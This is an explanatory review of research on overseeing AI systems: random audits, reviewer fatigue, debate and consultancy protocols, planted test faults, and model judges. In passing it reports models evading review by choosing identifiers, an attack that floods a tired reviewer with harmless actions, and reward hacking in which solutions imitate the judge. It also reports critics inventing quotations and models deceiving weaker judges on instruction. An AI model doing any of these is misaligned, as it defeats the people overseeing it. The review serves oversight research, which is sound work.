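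Someone who knew the rule and could choose the identifiers could avoid review altogether, although Ezaki and colleagues did not test such an attack. The models did worse when told not to use the identifier or any other field, each selecting nothing in 96 attempts. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those numbers called for a review, so the test is weak evidence of how reliably the models would pick rare cases over a long period. It is simpler to have ordinary software draw the sample, using numbers that the system under review cannot see or influence.

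### When fewer checks catch more

If a judge draws cases at random and reliability depends only on a case's position in the queue, an extra check never lowers the expected number of faults caught, because it comes last and does not affect the earlier checks. Even if the judge's reliability has fallen to 20 per cent by then, the extra check might still catch a fault, though it may not be worth the time.

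A judge can catch more false claims by checking fewer claims if a longer queue makes the judge hurry from the start, as in the example of 24 and 40 claims. If a tenth of the claims are false, the judge catches an average of 2.2 false claims in the queue of 24 and 1.8 in the queue of 40. The same can happen when someone selects cases by risk. Lowering the threshold for review adds mostly harmless cases, and any that arrive before a dangerous one leave the judge with less attention for it.

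Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this second possibility in June 2026. The test set contained 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software, and many were deliberately hard to classify. By Turan's own labels, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard built from fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after *ℓ* reviews was

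max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. If *C* is 25, reliability is perfect for the first 25 reviews, 80 per cent after 35 and 20 per cent from 65 onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions undetected at that share | Undetected when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
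| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, reviewing everything let through 57 per cent of the dangerous actions, compared with 42 per cent at the best setting. These results come from a simulation with no human participants. Turan chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to data, and states that the pattern follows directly from it. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the simulation probably understates the share of dangerous actions that would get through.

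The order of the actions in the test set probably also accounts for part of the 57 per cent. If the actions arrived in random order, the formula implies that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw everything would miss about 51 per cent of the dangerous ones on average.

If the reviewer took actions in order from the highest risk score to the lowest, the reversal would disappear, because lowering the threshold would only add cases at the end and could never increase undetected danger. But a coding agent waiting for permission cannot hold all its actions to be sorted at the end of the day. A judge with a batch of finished claims can start with the riskiest, so the case for reviewing fewer claims is weaker there.

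Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one past the tired reviewer 40 per cent of the time. When the guard sent 26 per cent, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with 250. A fixed number of random checks would keep the reviewer fresh, but an attacker who doubled the number of harmless actions would halve the chance of the malicious one being checked.

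Choosing cases by risk can still save a lot of work. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that decides, case by case, whether to accept an AI system's decision or send it to a human auditor. The method keeps the share of errors that go unaudited below a chosen limit, whatever the pattern of cases. In experiments on screening harmful requests, annotating text and labelling data, it needed substantially fewer audits than the comparison methods. But the limit does not cover errors that auditors miss in the cases they check. If 10 per cent of errors go unaudited and a tired auditor catches 80 per cent of the rest, 28 per cent of all errors get through.

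### Mixing random checks with follow-up questions

Zhang and colleagues let the judge mix random checks with questions based on suspicion. With random checks alone, the judge would have to ignore suspicious answers, and a judge who only follows suspicions can be led away from the error. In each round, the judge picks a check at random from a complete list with a fixed probability, λ, and otherwise asks whatever the dialogue suggests. The system sees the question but not how it was chosen.

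Their guarantee gives no credit for the judge's choice of follow-up questions, since a clever system might steer all of them towards sound parts of its argument. If a random check exposes a false claim with probability ρ when the judge carries it out correctly, then a false claim passes a correct check in the mixed review with probability at most

*q* = 1 − λρ.

In the conference schedule, ρ is 1/100. If the organiser reserves only a fifth of the rounds for random checks, *q* rises from 0.99 to 0.998, and the number of passed checks needed rises from 332 to 1,663. Neither number of checks is practical, but the comparison shows how much the freedom to ask follow-up questions reduces the guaranteed evidence.

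In practice, follow-up questions may catch far more errors than is assumed in the guarantee. If 5 per cent of an argument's steps are false and a judge makes 20 random checks with *d* at 0.9, the judge catches at least one error about 60 per cent of the time. If each check instead has a one-in-five chance of being random and is otherwise a follow-up question, the figure drops to 17 per cent when the follow-up questions never reach a false step, but rises to 96 per cent when a fifth of them do. The best mix of random checks and follow-up questions depends on how well the judge's suspicions match real errors, which nobody appears to have measured in judges of AI systems.

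### Planting known faults

All these calculations need a value for *d*, which random checks alone cannot supply, because nobody knows how many real faults the judge missed. Airports measure detection with software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to some images of passengers' belongings and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the planted images also make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback that real work seldom provides. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many planted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

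Organisers who plant false steps in debates would have to remove them before anyone used the argument. They would also have to leave those debates out of training, so that a system did not lose reward for an error it never made. If a judge catches 90 of 100 planted faults, the judge's true catch rate is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. A judge who makes 24 checks a day, with a planted fault in one of every 20, would take about 83 working days to see 100.

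Planted faults may also be easier to notice than real ones. In the airport study, 51 professional screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images. They judged 34 per cent to be unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly, for instance so that it cut through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would hide a weapon there. They judged 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of the images of a bag.

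Screeners at the airport detected 88 per cent of planted threats and found two thirds of the images realistic. If they detected every unrealistic one, they detected only about 82 per cent of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose because most of the images seemed realistic to screeners. But they warn of a security risk if screeners learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons.

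Judges could learn to spot errors planted to test them if, for instance, the organisers always alter a number. If a judge catches 90 per cent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, an organisation that checks 11 per cent of claims will catch under 6 per cent of the false ones while believing it catches about 10. Real errors from earlier AI arguments would make better test cases than invented ones.

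## When a simpler review does as well

Debate needs an opponent, and divided review needs a tree of smaller questions. Three simpler procedures need neither. The judge can look only at the answer, question the system that gave it (a consultancy), or read the whole argument once (a one-shot check). The table compares the options for the 1,000-step bridge argument, assuming two minutes a step and the 20-minute limit from the 2019 trial debate.

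| Procedure | Judge's time | Expertise needed | Main threat to accuracy | What the organisers must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Minutes | Enough to recognise a right answer | The judge never sees step 618 | The answer can stand without the argument |
| Consultancy | As long as the judge keeps asking | Enough to ask about the right step | The system hides the evidence | The judge's questions will reach the error |
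| One-shot check | More than 33 hours | Enough to follow every step | Lapses during a long read | The judge stays reliable to the end |
| Free-text debate | About 20 minutes | Enough to weigh two arguments | Rhetoric, or a weak opponent | The opponent finds the error and explains it |
| Cross-examination | About 2 minutes | Enough to check one step | One botched check decides everything | The opponent finds the error and reports it |
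| Amplification | 1,111 short tasks | A little for each task | Mistakes pass upwards unnoticed | The parts can be judged separately |

No experiment appears to have compared all six on the same claims.

Judging the answer alone is enough when the answer is easy to confirm. If a system names a factor of a 600-digit number, anyone with a computer can check it by division. A debate about the factor would take longer and give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

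A complete check can also beat a random one. The conference organiser needed 332 passed checks because random draws repeat some requirements and miss others. Zhang and colleagues point out that going through all 100 requirements once would settle the question if every check were correct. An organiser who is 90 per cent reliable would miss a lone conflict 10 per cent of the time in one pass. Two independent passes would take 200 checks and miss it 1 per cent of the time. Over so many checks, the organiser would probably also flag a conflict that doesn't exist, so software is better suited to the job.

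### One large check or five small ones

Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on the earlier multiplication example, with the same 120 units of effort and targets of 5 per cent false acceptance and 10 per cent false rejection. Each table has 20 rows and 20 columns, and the judge has a tool that never makes arithmetic mistakes.

In the one-shot check, the judge uses the tool to multiply the tables in full and compares the results. This exposes any error if the judge does it correctly, so the chance of false acceptance is at most the chance of a botched check. The effort formula from the earlier section puts the judge's reliability at

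0.995 × exp(−0.20 / 3.40) ≈ 0.938.

Here 0.995 is the highest reliability the model allows, 0.20 is the assumed mental load of the check, and 3.40 reflects the judge's expertise. False acceptance could therefore reach 6.2 per cent, which misses the target.

In the local review, the judge makes five of the random-list checks described earlier, spending 24 units of effort on each. Even when done correctly, a check passes a wrong product up to half the time. But the assumed load of each check is only 0.010 to 0.014, so the judge performs it correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. After five checks, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3 per cent.

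The first three rows below are results from the paper. The last applies the same formula to local checks that are twice as demanding.

| Review | False acceptance at most | False rejection at most | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 6.2% | No |
| Five local checks | 3.3% | 8.9% | Yes |
| One full multiplication, half the load | 3.4% | 3.4% | Yes |
| Five local checks, twice the load | 3.3% | 10.5% | No |

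If the one-shot load is half the 0.20 that Zhang and colleagues assumed, the simpler review is better overall. It accepts slightly more false claims than the local review but rejects less than half as many true ones. It would meet both targets at any load up to 0.157.

The result depends on load because effort hardly matters in this example. With these settings, about 23 units of effort reach the ceiling of 0.995, so the one-shot judge gains nothing from the other 97, and the local judge can split the effort five ways without loss. Raising the judge's expertise from 10 to about 27 would also make the one-shot check work, but the formula measures expertise on an arbitrary scale.

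Nobody has measured the load of either review. The assumed loads are 0.20 for the full multiplication and 0.06 in total for the five local checks, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. The full multiplication takes 15,600 additions and multiplications and the local checks take 11,700, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. If load followed these operation counts, the local checks could reject 11.3 per cent of correct products, and neither review would meet both targets. Operation counts are a poor guide to mental load when a tool does the arithmetic, but there is no better one.

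The percentages are also only upper limits, so the review with the worse guarantee might still make fewer mistakes in practice.

Zhang and colleagues propose a study in which human judges would review the same claims for the same total time, either in one check, in local checks with all the evidence laid out, or in local checks with evidence on request. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of dividing the work, and comparing the last two would show whether questioning the system adds anything. If the true rates of false acceptance in two groups were 6.2 and 3.3 per cent, the study would need about 820 reviews of false claims per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

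Until someone tests this, the sensible guess is that dividing a review helps when the whole is far harder to keep in mind than its parts. It would probably help with 1,000 steps of reasoning about a bridge, but not with a one-page calculation.

### Human judges in 2023 and 2024

The best evidence on human judges is now dated. Michael and colleagues collected it between February and August 2023, using GPT-4 for the debates and consultancies that involved an AI system. The judges were all human and could not read the story in dispute.

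| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

In 91 per cent of debates, the judge began by giving each answer between a 45 and 55 per cent chance of being right, so judging the answer alone would have been close to guessing at random. Judges did much better than that in both debate and consultancy, and with human debaters, they were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

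The gap between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between judges, the probability of seeing so large a gap by chance was a little under 5 per cent. The adjustment was needed because the researchers added consultancy in June, so the two methods did not have the same mix of judges at the same stage of practice. The consultant also had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and human consultants who did so fooled the judge in 40 per cent of cases. Consultancy would look better if the consultant chose its own answer and was usually right.

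Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and debates saved little reading compared with consultancies. Debates took about a third fewer rounds, but each round was longer. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average round length gives about 3,600 characters of argument for a human debate and 4,000 for a human consultancy, a saving of roughly a tenth. Judges still agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or leaving something out.

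The judges' scores also help show whether the time was well spent. Each score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50/50 at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, and judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24. Consultancy judges were right three times in four, but confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds brought their average below the score for stopping at 50/50.

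Judges also stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A judge who was 90 per cent confident needed to gain only about two percentage points of confidence to offset the scoring penalty for another round. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges were also put off by the effort of judging another round, which the scoring did not account for. This hints that effort shapes verdicts, but the researchers did not measure fatigue.

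The judges did not need to know the stories, but most had experience of competitive debating. Their skill varied, and the better half were right in at least 90 per cent of human debates. An organisation that hired judges without debating experience might see lower accuracy.

Debate helped less when judges could see the evidence. Michael and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which judges had 90 seconds with the story and then read one or two turns of debate, which did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues, who used both human and model judges, found that debate beat consultancy when the passage was hidden from the judge, but by less when the judge could read it. Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones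 on mathematics, code, logic and questions with images, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

This is probably because a debater's quotations help a judge a great deal when the judge has no other access to the text, and much less when the judge can read it directly. The judge of the bridge argument is somewhere in between, with access to all the drawings but no time to read them.

### Weak models judging stronger ones

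Elasky and colleagues studied judges that could see everything, all of them models. A stronger model answered one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a critic first stated whether it agreed with the answer, and why. In the consultancy version, only the answering model spoke. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so the comparison avoided the main way the 2023 study was unfair to consultancy.

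The accuracy score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. The changes for the other two pairs, +1.4 and −0.2 points, could both be due to chance.

Debate helped when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was from the answer alone. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no such advantage, but the judges still relied on its opinion in place of some of their own checking. In a sample of one such judge's correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic and only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

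Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. But the comparison suggests a simple test to run before setting up a debate. The organisers give the critic and the judge the same set of answers with known verdicts. If the critic does no better than the judge working alone, the organisers can skip the debate.

In consultancy, hearing the answering model defend its work made judges more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a second consultant did not reliably close the gap with debate on the programming problems, so the critic's benefit did not come only from extra computation. With the successful pairs, adding a critic reduced how often judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often they rejected right ones.

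With the successful pairs, most of the debate was unnecessary. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. The simplest procedure that kept the benefit was therefore an answer, one independent critique and a verdict.

On this evidence, giving human judges the same short format would be risky. In the 2023 study, judges who reached wrong verdicts had often stopped after one round. The models could see the whole problem and test the critic's objection, while the people had to wait for the other debater to answer it. One critique should be enough when the judge can look up what it alleges, such as the steel grade in step 618, but otherwise the other debater's reply matters.

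### Training with debate

A critic can also be useful in training even when it adds little to any single verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's verdicts supply the reward. The answering system learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model, kept fixed during training, judged whether each final answer was right. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

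In the simpler version, the judge saw only the solution. The answering system's accuracy on problems held back from training peaked at 72.6 per cent, then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the simpler version and training on the true answers.

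The gain of two percentage points at the peak is small. The stability matters more, because on questions with no known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. Two other simple remedies failed. Showing the judge a pair of solutions to choose between led to faster exploitation, and making the system number its steps lowered peak accuracy.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, its objections grew longer and, because the judge favoured length, it won on almost every problem, which must have included many with correct solutions. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words kept the contest balanced but prevented the critic from explaining a subtle error fully. The researchers think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the organisers restrict them. Even with limits, a critic facing a deliberately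 weakened judge invented quotations from the solution.

Debate also required more training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep learning stable with two players, and only half of each batch of examples was used to train the system to solve problems.

The experiment qualifies the finding that rebuttals are unnecessary. A reply to the critic added nothing with the standard judge, but it partly made up for the limits on the weakened judge, which had to decide in fewer than 50 words and without private reasoning. If a tired person resembles the weakened judge, a reply might help late in the day, but it would also give that person more to read. No experiment has tried this with people.

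### How much realism the mathematics needs

As with the review itself, a simple analysis of the judge may do as well as an elaborate one. Assuming that the judge's reliability stays constant makes it possible to prove clean theorems, such as one showing that a judge needs to read only 23 bits to settle a dispute about a million-gate circuit. The assumption also helps rule out protocols, since one that fails with a tireless judge is unlikely to succeed with a tired one.

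Adding effort and fatigue makes the modeled judge more like a person, but it also requires a load for every check, a level of expertise for every judge, and two functions that turn these into reliability. Different choices of these values can make either review in the matrix example win. Until someone measures them, the extra detail makes the assumptions easier to see but doesn't strengthen the support for the conclusion.

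The workable lengths are also harder to find when the judge divides a fixed amount of time among the checks. The judge's reliability in each round then depends on the number of checks, and the range of workable lengths can have gaps. If reliability in each round is fixed in advance, the workable lengths form one unbroken range, such as 2 to 11 checks.

Suppose a check done correctly always exposes a false claim, and a botched one always passes it. A judge who spends an hour on a single check botches it 1 time in 1,000. With 20 or 30 minutes per check, the judge botches 1 in 20. The review should accept at most 1 in 500 false claims and reject at most 20 per cent of true ones.

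| Checks in one hour | False acceptance at most | False rejection at most | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 9.8% | No |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 14.3% | Yes |

Using one check or three works, but using two doesn't. An organisation that had confirmed the shortest and longest workable lengths therefore could not assume that the lengths in between were safe.

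The simpler analysis is good enough for many purposes. In the earlier example, reliability starts at 98.5 per cent and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round, so a two-check review accepts at least 96.9 per cent of true claims. Ignoring the decline gives 97.0 per cent, a difference too small to change any organisation's plans.

For longer reviews, the organisers can keep the simple formula and use the judge's lowest reliability. This is safe because every earlier check is at least as reliable. In the same example, this method allows reviews of 2 to 9 checks, while the detailed calculation allows 2 to 11. The organisers lose only two possible lengths and don't have to model the whole decline.

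The detailed model is worth using when no length is acceptable under the safe version, or when the organisers have to decide how to divide a fixed number of hours. Even then, shortening the shift may work better. If the judge is only 80 per cent reliable by late afternoon, a better estimate of the decline will not make the last review of the day safer.

### Replacing a tired judge with a model

A model judge can start its thousandth debate in the same state as its first if the organisers keep the model fixed and clear its memory between debates. This brings it closer than any person to the unchanging judge that the theorems assume, though it can still be consistently wrong.

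Some warning signs also mean something different when the judge is a model. When the mathematics system trained without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a person, this would look like habituation. But the judge had not changed, so the solutions it was reading must have caused the decline, and rest or rotation would not have helped.

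Lack of knowledge is a more basic problem. Zhang and colleagues ran simulated reviews in which one model, the judge, questioned another and accepted or rejected its answer. The judge could ask anything and did not follow the rules in their theorems, so these reviews were close to ordinary consultancies. The table shows how often the judge accepted the first answer unchanged. The science questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult problems, and the harder questions come from Humanity's Last Exam.

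| Answering model and judge | Questions | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Ratio of true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, judged by Haiku 4.5 | Science | 14.9% | 66.9% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, judged by GPT-5.4-mini | Science | 4.4% | 54.2% | 12.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, judged by Haiku 4.5 | Harder | 32.1% | 25.0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5, judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harder | 36.9% | 73.5% | 2.0 |

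The ratio in the last column measures how credible an acceptance is. At a ratio of 1, an acceptance would be worthless as evidence. Haiku had the same instructions throughout, and its acceptance was useful evidence for an answer on the science questions but no evidence for it on the harder ones. On those harder questions, acceptance may have been slight evidence against the answer, though the difference could be chance. The GPT-5.4-mini ratio is uncertain because it rests on only two false acceptances.

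The researchers also told Sonnet to defend answers it knew were wrong. Haiku accepted 6 per cent of these, or 9 per cent when Sonnet also knew that its judge was a smaller model, a difference that could be chance. Both rates are below the 15 per cent for honest mistakes, but the deliberate errors covered all the science questions, including easy ones. Sonnet was also deceiving under instruction, and training could produce more effective deception.

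*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges able to reason at length learned to write adversarial answers that a stronger reference judge also rated highly. The same answers did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that also relies on a model judge. If this holds for debate, checking one model's verdicts with another could miss the errors that training produced.

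Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that model judges also favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. These errors are systematic, so asking the same judge eight times and averaging, as in the mathematics experiment, does not remove them. People are biased too, as the Brown University study showed, so the useful comparison is between a particular model and a particular group of tired people on the same claims. With the made-up human error rates from earlier, the afternoon ratio was 2.7. Haiku would do better than a judge with that ratio on the science questions but worse on the harder ones.

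If a model does replace the afternoon judge, a rested person can recheck some of its verdicts in the morning. At 20 minutes each, one person can recheck 24 a day. If the organisers choose them at random and the person finds no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that the model is wrong in no more than about 12 per cent of cases. After five such days, the limit falls to about 2.5 per cent. Both figures assume the person's own verdicts are right.
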